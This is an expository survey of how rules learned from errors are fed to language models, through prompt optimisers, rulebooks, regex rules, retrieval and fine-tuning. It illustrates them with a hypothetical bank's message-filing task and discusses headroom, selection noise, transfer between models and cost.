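The cheat sheets kept about three quarters of the gain from many examples with about a twentieth of the text. Their lead over the best retrieval method was small. The researchers chose these tasks because many examples beat a few on them by more than one point, so the result is weak evidence about tasks where extra examples don't help. The same sheets also helped Gemini 2.0 Flash in most cases.

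The method did poorly on a task about pronouns, where the right answer is "ambiguous" if logic alone doesn't settle whom the pronoun refers to. GPT-4.1 kept using common sense, for instance assuming that a meeting with a director takes place in the director's office. Honda and colleagues deleted the part of the sheet that encouraged this and added an instruction against it, and accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.7%. A bank could repair its own sheet in the same way, but it would have to notice the mistake first, because the method doesn't include a check on held-out data.

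### Choosing which rules to keep

A loop that adds a rule for each error soon produces a long list of overlapping rules. Two well-defined methods can shorten the list.

#### By description length

The system in *RIMRULE* learns rules from an agent's failed attempts to use software tools. In one attempt, the agent asked a genealogy tool for "Viacheslav I of Kiev's maternal grandfather" and got no data. A language model compared the failure with a correct run and wrote a general rule: when a question asks for a relation like this, first find the relatives in between, such as the mother. The system keeps a rule only if it helps on the question it came from, which is a weak check because a rule can easily fit a single case.

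The system then tries deleting each rule, or widening it from one tool to a whole category of tools. It accepts changes that reduce this sum:

total = α × (length of all rules in tokens) − [k log₂ p + (n − k) log₂(1 − p)]

Here n is the number of recorded failures, k is the number that the rules correct, p is k/n, and α is the weight on each token. If the rules correct 70 of 100 failures, the second part is 88.1 bits. If deleting one rule lowers k to 69, the second part rises to 89.3 bits. With α at 0.1, the deletion is worthwhile only if the rule is longer than about 12 tokens.

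Oddly, the formula gives the same value for correcting 30 failures out of 100 as for correcting 70, and it gives zero for correcting none. *RIMRULE* argues that the search never ends up correcting none because it starts from rules that already work well. But this argument holds only if those rules correct more than half the failures, because below half, deleting a useful rule makes the total smaller.

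On ToolHop, a benchmark of questions that take several tool calls to answer, a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights scored 26.5% with no rules and 27.6% with all 72 proposed rules. Using description length to cut these to 67 rules raised the score to 31.1%, while asking a language model to merge the rules gave 27.5%. The two methods differ by only two or three answers, since the test had 70 questions. Results were similar on a second benchmark of 175 questions, where the scores were 56.6% with description length, 54.8% with the rules left unmerged and 52.1% with a language model's merging.

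The rules also helped with tools that never appeared in the training data. On 51 ToolHop questions involving such tools, the rules raised the score from 35.1% to 43.1%, while retrieved examples raised it to 37.9%.

#### By trying combinations

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, learn a rulebook in which each rule has a label, a trigger, exceptions and examples. Each rule stands alone, so people can read or change it without rechecking the others. If no rule applies, the system gives a default label. If several apply, it chooses the label that comes first in a fixed order of priority.

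When a rule applies to a case it shouldn't, a language model adds an exception to the rule, as in the bank's second round. When no rule applies and the default is wrong, the model writes a new rule, as in the bank's first round.

The system asks the model whether each candidate rule applies to each validation case, with one request per pair. With 40 rules and 300 disputes, that takes 12,000 requests. Because the rules don't interact, the system can use the stored answers to score any of the roughly one trillion possible combinations of rules. It searches for the combination that maximizes macro-F1 on the validation cases minus a small penalty for each rule.

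The researchers tested the method with GPT-4.1 mini on long documents: contracts, reviews of scientific papers, and hospital discharge notes from which the model had to predict whether the patient would be readmitted. MIPROv2 is another prompt optimiser, which searches for instructions and examples together. The macro-F1 scores were as follows:

| Method | Contracts | Paper reviews | Readmission |
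|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with reasoning | 0.743 | 0.789 | 0.517 |
| MIPROv2 | 0.753 | 0.779 | 0.541 |
| GEPA | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.450 |
| Rulebook | 0.790 | 0.795 | 0.597 |
| Fine-tuned model with 4 billion weights | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.630 |

The rulebook clearly beat the other prompts only on readmission, where GEPA made the model worse than it was at the start. Fine-tuning beat the rulebook on all three tasks, but it used all 7,000 to 8,600 training documents, while the rulebook was learned from a small part of them. Using the 4-billion-parameter model instead of GPT-4.1 mini to learn and apply the rules lowered the rulebook's scores on contracts and reviews below those of a plain prompt.

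One of the readmission rules predicts a return to hospital when a cancer patient goes home with unstable disease or during intensive treatment. Its exceptions include stable patients who have not started treatment. In one test case, a patient with suspicious spots on the liver went home in stable condition to wait for a biopsy result. The plain prompt predicted readmission because the spots might be cancer. A small model that Zhou and colleagues trained on reasoning guided by the rulebook applied the exception and correctly predicted no readmission.

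### Rules that run without a language model

All the methods so far need a language model to read and apply the rules. *RuleChef* describes a system that writes rules as regular expressions, which are search patterns that an ordinary program can match against text. One of its patterns finds court case numbers by looking for "no." followed by digits, a slash and more digits.

The system accepts a change if the F1 score on held-out data does not fall or if precision (the share of the rules' answers that are correct) improves. In a test on finding personal information in court decisions, rules that a model wrote in one attempt had an F1 of 74.2 on items with a regular format, such as dates, and 7.4 on items defined by meaning, such as people and places. Repeated repairs without this check lowered the first score to 63.2 and raised the second to 38.2. With the check, repairs raised both scores,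 to 83.5 and 44.4. Each score comes from a single run, and scores varied by about 3 points between runs, but the differences here are larger than that.

When two rules give different answers, the system applies the one with the higher priority. If their priorities are equal, it applies the one with the higher precision on held-out data. A rule that was right both times it was applied has perfect precision but little evidence behind it, so the system compares precision using the lower end of a confidence interval (the Wilson bound). At the 95% level, that is 0.34 for two out of two and 0.89 for 95 out of 100, so the system chooses the better-tested rule.

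The closest test to the support desk used 200 customer questions from Banking77. The 126 learned rules answered 125 of them, 122 correctly, so precision was 97.6% but recall (the share of all questions answered correctly) was only 61.0%. Prompting a language model directly scored 98.0% on both. The paper gives the number of codes as five in one place and 25 in another, both far fewer than the bank's 77. Fixed patterns can recognise a question that contains "exchange rate", but customers describe a delayed transfer in too many ways for a list of patterns to catch them all.

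People can also help correct rules that are readable. One learned rule for quantities had an F1 of 5.7 because it also matched case numbers such as "1432/03". The researchers wrote one sentence telling the system never to match that pattern, and after one round of repairs the score was 35.6. The same round lowered the score on another type of item, which nobody had criticised, from 40.4 to 37.7, so hand-written corrections need the held-out check too.

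People can also run the whole loop themselves. *When F1 Is Not Enough* describes a method in which researchers find the categories that a model confuses, trace each confusion to its cause, rewrite the definitions where necessary, and test them on held-out texts. The revisions reduced the errors they targeted in both applications studied. Some revisions also helped other language models, while others helped only the model that had made the mistakes. A bank that changes models should therefore run its check again, even if its rules have not changed.

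## When learned rules help and when they fail

Learned rules improve a model's answers only when four things are true:

- A short rule settles a good share of the cases.
- The model doesn't already apply that rule.
- There are enough labelled data to tell a better rule from a luckier one.
- The model follows the rule once it is in the prompt.

All four conditions held for the bank's imaginary disputes, where two rounds of edits cut the errors from 60 to 22 out of 300. In real tasks one of them often fails, and this is hard to tell from the optimiser's output, which looks like sensible advice either way.

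### When there is no short rule to find

*Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) compared six ways of prompting, including a plain prompt and GEPA, on very hard exam questions. GEPA wrote rules about chemical notation and when a certain physics approximation applies, but every method got only two or three of 30 held-out questions right. On 190 graduate-level science questions, GEPA made 28 attempts to improve the prompt and accepted none. The model lacked knowledge that a few lines of advice could not supply.

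A search can also produce rules that cover only a single case. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* tests SkillOpt, a system that edits a file of written advice and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a selection set. For competition mathematics, the file included some reusable strategy, but also an identity about distances in a regular octahedron and a special case about triangles with sides 8, 15 and 17. Both come from training problems, so they lengthen the prompt and almost never apply to new problems.

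Results from two labelling tasks are closer to the bank's problem. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) ran GEPA on Qwen3.5-4B. The model's score rose by about 19 points at sorting questions into 50 types, but by only 1 to 2 points on Banking77's customer messages. The difference would make sense if the question types follow a scheme that a paragraph can describe and the customer messages don't, though Hu and Tang didn't test that explanation.

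### Headroom

For a text optimiser, headroom is the best score that any wording could reach minus the plain prompt's score:

H = s(max) − s(base)

Nobody can observe s(max). Finding a better prompt shows that the headroom was at least as large as the gain, but a failed search proves very little because a different search might succeed.

The two-model study of GEPA and SkillOpt used DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, which both reason before they answer. Every search began from a one-line prompt. The scores on held-out questions, out of 100, were as follows:

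| Task and model | One-line prompt | GEPA | SkillOpt | Prompt written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 79.4 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 82.2 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| Competition mathematics, DeepSeek | 85.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 | 86.8 |

No method beat the single-line instruction on HotpotQA, and with Qwen, GEPA returned that same line. GEPA's large HotpotQA gain with the much weaker Qwen3 8B came on a version of the task where the system had to search for its documents. In this test, the prompt already contained the necessary paragraphs, so there was no search strategy to learn.

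GEPA's prompt raised DeepSeek's mathematics score, but an audit of the answers found no case in which it corrected faulty reasoning. With the new prompt, DeepSeek went from wrong to right on 18 problems and from right to wrong on 4. In 12 of the 18, the model had used up its 4,096 output tokens without giving an answer, and the new prompt got it to finish. In the other 6, the original answer had the right value in a form that the scoring program rejected, such as "106" instead of "106°". There was no such audit for Qwen, so some of its larger gain could come from better mathematics.

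#### What kinds of shortfall a prompt can fix

Yang and Li argue that rewriting a prompt helps when a model makes errors of format or fails to follow instructions, but not when it lacks knowledge or has too little room for its answer. When they capped answers at 150 tokens, the score fell to 0.15, and none of the six methods restored it.

A structured search assembles a prompt from a fixed menu of roles, constraints, examples and output instructions. On three business tasks with Qwen3.8-Flash, the search that started from the plain prompt changed the score by no more than half a point. GEPA, which can write any prompt text, gained 0.2 points on the financial task with that model. With GPT-6, however, GEPA raised the financial score from 0.704 to 0.844. Part of the new prompt restated the scoring rules, which GEPA had inferred from feedback on failures. Deleting that passage lowered the score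 by 0.035, so about 0.105 of the gain came from clearer instructions about the calculations and accounting terms.

The flat result for structured search and the large gain for free-text search come from different models, so they don't show that free-text search finds gains that structured search misses. Yang and Li had to discard their structured-search runs on GPT-6 because the service they used had silently sent some requests to another model. Their standard test set also had only 20 examples.

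Smaller models fail more often on format, so they have more to gain. In *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2026), a model has to send each question to law, finance or healthcare, or reject it. Granite 4 Tiny rejected nearly everything and routed only 37.3% of valid questions correctly. A clearer layout of the instructions, with no search, raised that to 90.9%. Qwen3.5 2B already balanced routing and rejecting questions, and scored 90.6 overall. All three alternative prompts lowered its score, to between 70.4 and 81.6. GEPA wasn't the best method for any of the seven models that Šléher and colleagues optimised.

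#### How much depends on a bad start

Most published searches start from a prompt that nobody would deploy. A pilot for the two-model study instead started from a carefully written HotpotQA prompt. After about ten hours, GEPA returned that prompt unchanged, and SkillOpt rejected all 20 edits it had proposed.

Hu and Tang had Qwen3.5-4B repeatedly rewrite its own instructions, starting from one sentence. It gained 37 to 39 points on the 50 question types and 13 to 15 points on Banking77. The first round produced 90% to 112% of the final gain (above 100% because later rounds sometimes lowered the score). After that round, only 7% of rewrites for the question types and 20% for Banking77 improved on the current version.

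A bank can get most of the benefit by giving a strong model the label definitions and some example errors, and having it rewrite the bank's prompt once. A long search is worth trying only if a competent prompt still leaves errors that share a pattern.

The content of an edit may matter as well. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, examined 2,095 successive pairs of prompts from real searches. Two of their 60 statistical tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing. On tasks with a sequence of steps, such as joining the last letters of several words, edits that added redundant or irrelevant material were associated with gains 6.0 points lower. Edits that asked the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with gains 6.2 points higher. These associations may not be causal, because an optimiser may add such instructions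 precisely when a prompt is performing poorly.

### Selection noise

Suppose the bank tries 20 versions of its escalation rule on 100 disputes, and every version is in truth right 80% of the time. Chance alone spreads the measured scores, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points. If the errors of the 20 versions are independent, the highest of them lies on average about 1.87 standard errors above the truth. The winner will look about 7.5 points better than it is, scoring 87% or 88%, although the bank has gained nothing.

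In practice the versions face the same disputes and mostly give the same answers, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of c between any two versions, the expected excess becomes

1.87 × 4 × √(1 − c)

At c = 0.75, where two of these versions differ in correctness on about 8 disputes in 100, the excess is 3.7 points. Quadrupling the number of disputes would halve the excess again. A textbook approximation replaces 1.87 with √(2 ln K) for K versions, but Hu and Tang warn that it works only for large K. For 20 versions it gives 2.45, which is too high.

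The number of attempts matters when interpreting a validation gain. In the two-model study, GEPA and SkillOpt both had a validation gain of 6.0 points with DeepSeek on mathematics. GEPA compared 3 prompts on 100 problems. In a simulation of that comparison, luck alone gave a gain above 4.9 points only 5% of the time, and GEPA's prompt also did better on new problems. SkillOpt compared 20 edits on 50 problems, where luck alone typically gave 6.2 points, and its gain on new problems was only 0.4 points.

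In that study's worst reversal, SkillOpt's score on HotpotQA with Qwen rose by 15.6 points on the selection questions but fell by 3.2 on the test questions. Luck probably doesn't explain the difference. The starting point scored 62.0 on the selection questions, while the plain prompt scored 82.2 on the test questions, so the two measurements may not have been comparable.

#### The winner's curse in real searches

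The winner's curse is the overstatement of whichever option wins a noisy comparison. Hu and Tang measured it by rescoring a search's results on 600 questions the search had not used. In a part of the study with hypotheses fixed in advance, small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for many rounds. The final score exceeded the true accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

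GEPA's validation scores were also too optimistic. With 16 validation questions, its gains in percentage points were as follows:

| Task and starting prompt | Gain on the validation questions | Gain on 600 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 question types, plain start | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77, plain start | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School arithmetic, plain start | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| 50 question types, strong start | 25.0 | 1.6 |
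| Banking77, strong start | 25.0 | 4.1 |

With 256 validation questions, the two columns differed by at most 3 points. But the larger set didn't give GEPA a better prompt, perhaps because testing each candidate then uses 16 times as much of the budget, leaving less for finding new ones. In the rewriting loops, larger sets improved final accuracy on the 50 question types by 10.5 points for one model and 6.4 for another, but didn't improve it on school arithmetic.

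Hu and Tang tried two stricter acceptance tests, and neither beat keeping whatever scored best. One required a statistically significant improvement, and the other involved choosing edits on half the questions and confirming them on the other half. On the question types with 16 selection questions, the significance test missed 7.4 and 12.3 points of real gain, because a good edit rarely reaches significance on so few questions.

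Scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused questions removes the bias from the reported gain and takes only 128 runs of the model. The typical error is still about 6 points, so confirming a gain of 2 or 3 points takes several hundred labelled cases. The bank's 300 final-test disputes are enough to confirm its drop in errors from 20% to 7%, but too few to choose between two versions that differ by one point.

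### Requirements that the score leaves out

An optimiser raises the score its user chose, but a working prompt usually also has requirements that the score doesn't measure. Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, tested what happens to these requirements in a study with preregistered hypotheses. Their prompt told Claude Haiku 4.5 to reply with only a single JSON object (structured text that other programs can read), cite only titles that appeared in the supplied text, keep the answer within 20 words, and write "UNANSWERABLE" if the text was insufficient. GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad (which revises a prompt using a model's written criticism) then rewrote the prompt to raise a score that counted only correct answers.

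With optimised prompts, correct answers on HotpotQA rose from 19.3% to between 40.6% and 53.6%. The share of replies that broke the citation rule also rose, by 10.7 to 41.6 points, and replies seemed to break the other requirements more often too. Han and Kim traced nearly all of these extra breaches to one cause. The optimised prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON, and 14% to 47% of replies reached the 200-token limit before giving any answer. The study counted a missing answer as a breach of every requirement.

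With a limit of 1,024 tokens, every reply contained a readable answer, and replies broke the citation, length and "UNANSWERABLE" rules about as often as before or slightly less often. The share of correct answers rose further, to between 54.9% and 63.9%.

With the starting prompt, more than 90% of replies broke the JSON instruction, mostly by wrapping the object in formatting marks that simple software can strip. By the strict test, replies to the optimised prompts broke it less often. But at the larger limit, 26% to 62% of those replies put a passage of reasoning before the object, compared with 2.7% at the start, and a strict program can't read them. The optimised prompts still contained the instruction, and in 61 of 63 cases they kept the key phrase of a requirement.

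Han and Kim then gave a score of zero to any reply that broke a requirement. With GEPA, strictly valid replies rose from 19% to 74%, but correct answers fell by 6 points. With TextGrad, strictly valid replies rose from 64% to 78%, but correct answers fell by 14 points. MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt every time. These results come from one model and a small search budget, and the harm appeared on only one of the three tasks.

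The routing experiment found a similar trade-off with safety. When Granite 4 Tiny began to route valid questions properly, its rejection rate for unsafe messages fell from almost 100% to 86%. A bank should therefore test its optimised prompt under the real output limit, and count unreadable replies and wrongly accepted messages as well as measuring accuracy.

### Moving rules to another model

Labels are expensive, so a bank would like to keep its learned rules when it replaces its model. Prompts that GEPA optimized for Qwen3 8B gave GPT-4.1 mini about three quarters of the gain it got from prompts optimized for GPT-4.1 mini itself.

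*Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran, 2026) describes a case where several models share one set of written advice. GPT-5 wrote thousands of short instructions for medical exam questions, including warnings about mistakes that four small Qwen and Gemma models had made. When those four models and another small model, Ministral 3 3B, used the instructions, their accuracy rose by 10.6 points on average. Judging by the averages, Ministral gained about as much as the others, even though none of the warnings were based on its mistakes.

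Advice about how to prompt a particular kind of model does worse. Yang and Li tried general rules like this, such as strengthening the format instructions for models that often get JSON wrong. On the financial task with Qwen3.8-Flash, searches that started from these rules averaged 0.31, against 0.67 for the plain prompt, because several runs scored close to the minimum. The same kind of guidance also made the result of a search on GPT-6 slightly worse, though that comparison is a single small run.

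A plausible interpretation is that a learned rule transfers to other models if it describes the task, but not if it corrects one model's habits. "Escalate unrecognised payments" should help any model that lacked this rule, while "Finish within the token limit and box the answer" helps only a model that fails to do so. The mixed results of moving revised political-science codebooks between models also fit this interpretation.

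### When the model has the rule and doesn't apply it

Models can ignore a definition that conflicts with a label's familiar name, as the experiments with reassigned definitions showed. They also make errors when they have to combine rules. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuleWorld, a benchmark built from millions of invented rules, such as "if X is happy, then X will go to the forest". Common sense doesn't help with these, so the model has to find and use the right rules.

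Models from late 2025 and early 2026 received 1,000 rules in the prompt, written in ordinary English. Some questions needed one rule, some needed several independent ones, and some needed a chain of two to four steps in which each conclusion leads to the next. Accuracy was as follows:

| Model | One rule | Several independent rules | Chain of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 76.0% | 28.0% |
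| GPT-5.5 | 80.0% | 91.1% | 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 86.0% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 90.0% | 72.4% | 38.0% |

Chains are hard because errors multiply, so accuracy that would be tolerable for a single rule gives lower scores over several steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes k steps with probability pᵏ. GPT-5.5's 46.7%, averaged over chains of two, three and four steps, corresponds to a p of about 0.77, and Claude's 64.3% to about 0.86.

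Much of the difficulty is picking the right rules from the list. When Yu and colleagues supplied only the rules that each question needed, three models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, averaged between 74% and 90%. The same models averaged between 51% and 68% when given all 1,000 rules.

A bank's escalation policy has far fewer than 1,000 rules, but they can depend on one another in chains. The limit for a dispute might depend on the type of customer, which might depend on the type of account. It is safer to have ordinary code look up these intermediate facts and to put only the final condition in the prompt.

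#### Learning from a grammar book

Grammar is a natural test of combining rules, because one short sentence may need a plural, agreement and a verb ending at once. In the earlier grammar-book study, the example sentences had an advantage over the explanations because they also supplied vocabulary.

Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, removed that advantage. They enciphered French and Latin to make languages that no model had seen, and put the dictionary entries for the needed words in every prompt. Some prompts added only the example translations from a grammar book, and others added the full excerpt, with both explanations and examples. They tested the outdated GPT-4o mini, and then fine-tuned it on worked solutions for the French-based languages. The share of exactly correct translations from English, with step-by-step reasoning,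 was as follows:

| What the translation required | Words and examples | Words and full excerpt | Full excerpt, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | 15% | 66% | 98% |
| Plural nouns with masculine adjectives | 2.5% | 31% | 95% |
| Verbs with plural nouns | 0% | 8% | 91% |
| Verbs with masculine nouns and adjectives | 0% | 2% | 86% |
| Latin verbs with subjects and objects | 1% | 3% | 3% |

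With vocabulary held equal, the explanations helped considerably, but their benefit shrank quickly as the number of rules grew. Fine-tuning taught the model to apply written grammar, but only the kinds it had practised. In the other direction, from the invented languages into English, accuracy on the Latin-based languages fell from about 10% to about 1%. Stronger models would surely do better on the simple rows. The decline from row to row resembles what happened with the chains in RuleWorld, which the much stronger models of 2026 still found hard.

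### Finding the right rule in a large store

Retrieving only the rules that apply, so that a long list doesn't distract the model, worked badly with invented rules. Qwen2.5 7B, an older and smaller model, averaged 30.3% with 1,000 rules in the prompt and 28.6% with rules retrieved by hybrid search. With 10,000 rules, which are too many for its prompt, retrieval gave 19.4%. Letting the model search repeatedly gave about the same. The right rules can be hard to find because a rule about "X" shares few words with a question about a particular person, and the rule for the second step of a chain may have nothing in common with the question.

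Yu and colleagues trained a small component that selects rules inside the model, with a new selection at each step. It reached 84.8% with 1,000 rules and 57.0% with 10,000. Four-step chains in the larger store still mostly failed, with success rates of 14% to 24%.

Retrieval has worked better where the rules came with the problems they solve. In the medical experiment, each of GPT-5's instructions covered three similar training questions and contained background facts, a procedure and common mistakes. According to one, doctors who suspect a dangerously swollen colon should order a plain x-ray first and avoid colonoscopy. The search retrieved the five instructions whose training questions were closest to the new question. Alkiek and colleagues found that this raised average accuracy from 64.3% to 74.9%, while textbook passages raised it by 3.9 points and five random instructions lowered it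 by 2.0. The gains were only 3.3 points on law questions and 2.4 on mathematics questions.

Part of the medical gain comes from what is effectively document retrieval. Only the background facts corrected answers to questions that a small model got wrong on every attempt, while the procedures and warnings corrected answers to questions it got right only some of the time.

Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, built a much larger store of 32 million short procedures taken from published reasoning by other models. Each procedure is stored with the small question it answers. The model writes down the problem it is stuck on, a search matches this against the stored questions, and the matching procedure is added to the model's reasoning. Across three models and six tests in mathematics, science and programming, average accuracy rose from 0.500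 to 0.580. Retrieved web pages, complete solutions and small libraries of general strategies mostly did no better than using no retrieval.

That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the procedures, because the system also generates eight answers and keeps the ones with the shortest reasoning. Doing the same without retrieval gives an average of 0.533, so the procedures account for about 0.047 of the 0.080 gain.

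Both successful systems search by comparing one question with another, whereas the searches in RuleWorld compared a question with the text of a rule. Nobody has tested the effect of that difference on its own, but comparing questions is easy to implement. A bank with several hundred filing rules could store each rule with the messages that led to it, and retrieve the rule whenever a new message resembles them.

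## Combining the methods, and what each costs to run and to change

Retrieved rules lengthen every prompt, and the bank pays for the extra text each time a customer writes. Fine-tuning the rules into the model's weights avoids this, but the bank can't then correct a rule by editing a sentence. Several recent experiments try to get the benefits of both by using one method to prepare material for another.

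### Written rules trained into the weights

A bank with a good rulebook may have hardly any solved examples to train on. *SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) has a model write the training data from the rules and as few as three sample questions.

The model first splits the rulebook into single rules. A version without instruction training then picks a few rules that could apply together, because the instruction-trained version kept picking the same ones. The instruction-trained version writes a question that needs those rules, checks every rule on the list, and keeps only the ones the question requires. It answers the question with just those rules in its context. Training then adjusts the weights so the model gives the same answer from the question alone.

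The loss compares the probability that the model gives each possible next token with the rules (P) and without them (Q):

L = Σ P(token) × ln(P(token) / Q(token))

Suppose the model gives the fee "14" a probability of 0.9 and "15" a probability of 0.1 when it can read the rules, and gives each a probability of 0.5 when it can't. The loss is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. The loss falls to zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

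In the main test, Qwen3 8B had to work out the price of a shopping basket under 30 discount rules. After training on about 8,000 machine-written questions, it got 36% of the prices right with no rules in its prompt. The untrained model with all 30 rules in its prompt got roughly 26%, calculated from the 37.7% relative gain that Asawa and colleagues report. Training on only the three sample questions gave 3%. Training on the 8,000 questions with all 30 rules in the context for every answer gave 30%, so picking out the applicable rules helped.

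That last result makes the comparison with prompting a little unfair. The trained model learned from answers written with a short list of rules, while the prompted model had to find the right ones among 30. A system that looked up the applicable rules for each basket would be a stronger baseline. The main comparisons also don't include a model with the rules in both its prompt and its weights.

Longer texts were harder. With 20,000 tokens of basketball trade regulations, the trained model needed 16,000 questions to match the prompted one. On the discount rules, Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.5% with the rules in the prompt and 3.4% after training. A model that can't apply the rules when it reads them produces poor training data for itself.

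The method also takes more work than "three examples" suggests. Checking 30 rules against 8,192 questions takes 245,760 judgements, and Asawa and colleagues trained all the weights on eight H100 processors because LoRA did worse. A score of 36% is also too low for a shop to use. An ordinary program that applies the discounts exactly produced the test's answer key, and a bank with rules this precise should use such a program too.

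### Hints that disappear after training

In *Fine-Tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills*, Ibrahim, Rozanov and Rei (2025) ran agents on a text-based household game and a simulated online shop, and had GPT-4o turn each failed attempt into one to four short hints, such as to open a container before putting something in it. The agents then tried the training tasks again with three retrieved hints in the prompt. Ibrahim and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the model on only the successful attempts, with the hints removed.

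They compared this with hints in the prompt and with fine-tuning on successes that the agent had achieved without hints. The results for two sizes of Qwen2.5, averaged over two styles of agent, were as follows:

| Task and model size | Plain agent | Hints in the prompt | Trained on unhinted successes | Trained on hinted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, 14 billion weights | 79.9% | 82.1% | 85.5% | 91.0% |
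| Household, 7 billion | 26.5% | 71.3% | 62.7% | 73.9% |
| Shop score, 14 billion | 60.9 | 67.1 | 72.1 | 72.4 |
| Shop score, 7 billion | 28.1 | 18.5 | 54.4 | 61.0 |

The combination scored highest in every row, but with the larger model its lead over ordinary fine-tuning in the shop is negligible. In the household game, its 5.6-point lead with that model equals 15 of 268 attempts, or about two standard errors, and comes from a single training run.

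In the bottom row, hints in the prompt made the small model worse at shopping, apparently by steering it towards the wrong product details, but training on hinted attempts helped it. The shopping training data included only attempts that scored at least 67, which kept out most of the hints' bad effects. The trained larger model used 4,270 tokens per shopping task, compared with 11,050 with hints in the prompt. Fine-tuning without hints saved just as many tokens.

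### Training a model to use examples

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. If a bank fine-tunes a model on its filed messages, the model might then ignore prompt examples taken from the first messages staff file under a new code. One remedy is to put solved examples in the context during training as well, so the loss becomes −log P(y | C, x), where C is the set of examples.

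Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) show in *Contrast Matters* that the choice of C determines whether this works. They trained four open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, mainly on translation from English into four languages, and then varied how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the test input.

Models fine-tuned with random examples in the prompt learned to ignore the examples, because random ones rarely help with the training task. These models hardly improved when the prompt included a close match, and on inputs with a close match they did worse than models fine-tuned with no examples. Models fine-tuned with the most similar examples used close matches well but did poorly on inputs without one. They were also more likely to copy an answer from the prompt whether or not it fit.

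Malu and colleagues therefore mix random and similar examples in training. If the mixing setting is 0.4, then 60% of the training inputs come with random examples, 20% with the most similar ones, and 20% with one similar example among random ones. Some inputs also come with a paraphrase of the input and its correct answer. Models trained this way were among the best at every level of similarity, and the same was true for writing database queries.

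So training with examples beats plain fine-tuning if the examples vary in relevance, and can lose to it if they don't. The lead at the highest similarity is probably overstated, because some of those test prompts contain a paraphrase of the input with its correct answer, and only the mixed method was trained on prompts like that. The tests used at most five examples and no classification tasks, so they don't directly cover filing messages. The hybrid world models that did best in 17 of 20 combinations fit the same pattern.

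In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen2.5 7B completed 29.9% of tasks in the standard version of the household game unaided, 83.6% with retrieved records of past attempts, and 94.1% after LoRA training. Because the standard test tasks closely resemble the training tasks, they also held out whole groups of tasks. Training the model with retrieved attempts in its context substantially improved success on these held-out tasks. A bank that adds a 78th code similarly has messages unlike those its model was trained on, and it can supply a few filed examples long before it has enough to retrain.

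### New documents merged into an instruction-following model

When the search returns the wrong passage, the model can rely only on what it learned in training. Training an instruction-following model on plain documents tends to damage its ability to follow instructions. This may be one reason retrieval with training did worse than retrieval alone in the experiments by Ovadia and colleagues.

Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, avoid this by training a different copy. Developers of open models often publish two versions, a base model that only continues text and an instruction-following model made from it. Bhushan and colleagues train a LoRA update on the base model, using the documents and a small set of machine-written questions and answers. They then add the update to the other version:

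W(new) = W(instruct) + α × ΔW

Here ΔW is the update learned on the base model, and α is chosen between 0.25 and 1 to score best on validation questions. During training, the base model uses the other version's token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, so that the update suits the model it will be added to. On a technical manual, accuracy after a failed search was 79.3% with this step and 73.1% without it.

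The results for Mistral 7B on that manual and on ten long general articles were as follows. A larger model judged the answers.

| Source and model | Question only | Search succeeds | Search fails | All questions, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, original model | 53.7% | 86.3% | 54.2% | 71.8% |
| Manual, merged model | 73.8% | 92.1% | 79.3% | 86.6% |
| Articles, original model | 17.6% | 82.3% | 14.7% | 50.4% |
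| Articles, merged model | 25.8% | 83.9% | 21.8% | 54.6% |

On the manual, the combination clearly beat both retrieval alone (71.8%) and the trained weights alone (73.8%). On the articles, it beat retrieval by about 4 points, which is close to the margin of error.

Judging from the figures, the search in these tests found the right passage for only 53% to 57% of questions. At the bank's rate of 85%, the same accuracies on the manual would give 81.5% for the original model (0.85 × 86.3 + 0.15 × 54.2) and 90.2% for the merged one. The gain of about 9 points is still worthwhile, but well below the 15 in the table.

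Bhushan and colleagues' method did not always beat its rivals, although they describe it as consistently better. For Llama 3.1 8B with retrieval, it scored 80.2%, while an earlier method that trains on machine-written questions covering the whole text scored 82.8%. With Mistral, the earlier method scored only 38.8% on the articles because its questions covered some topics many times and others hardly at all.

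If a transfer fee changes and the search then fails, a merged model may fall back on the old fee and state it confidently, where the original model might have declined to answer. The method is better suited to manuals that rarely change.

### When a trained model pays for itself

Suppose the bank's prompt for filing messages has 10,000 tokens. The customer's message and short instructions take 500, and the remaining 9,500 hold about 250 filed messages. A trained model needs only the 500. If training and upkeep cost F dollars, and the extra text costs c dollars per query, training pays after N queries:

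N = F / c

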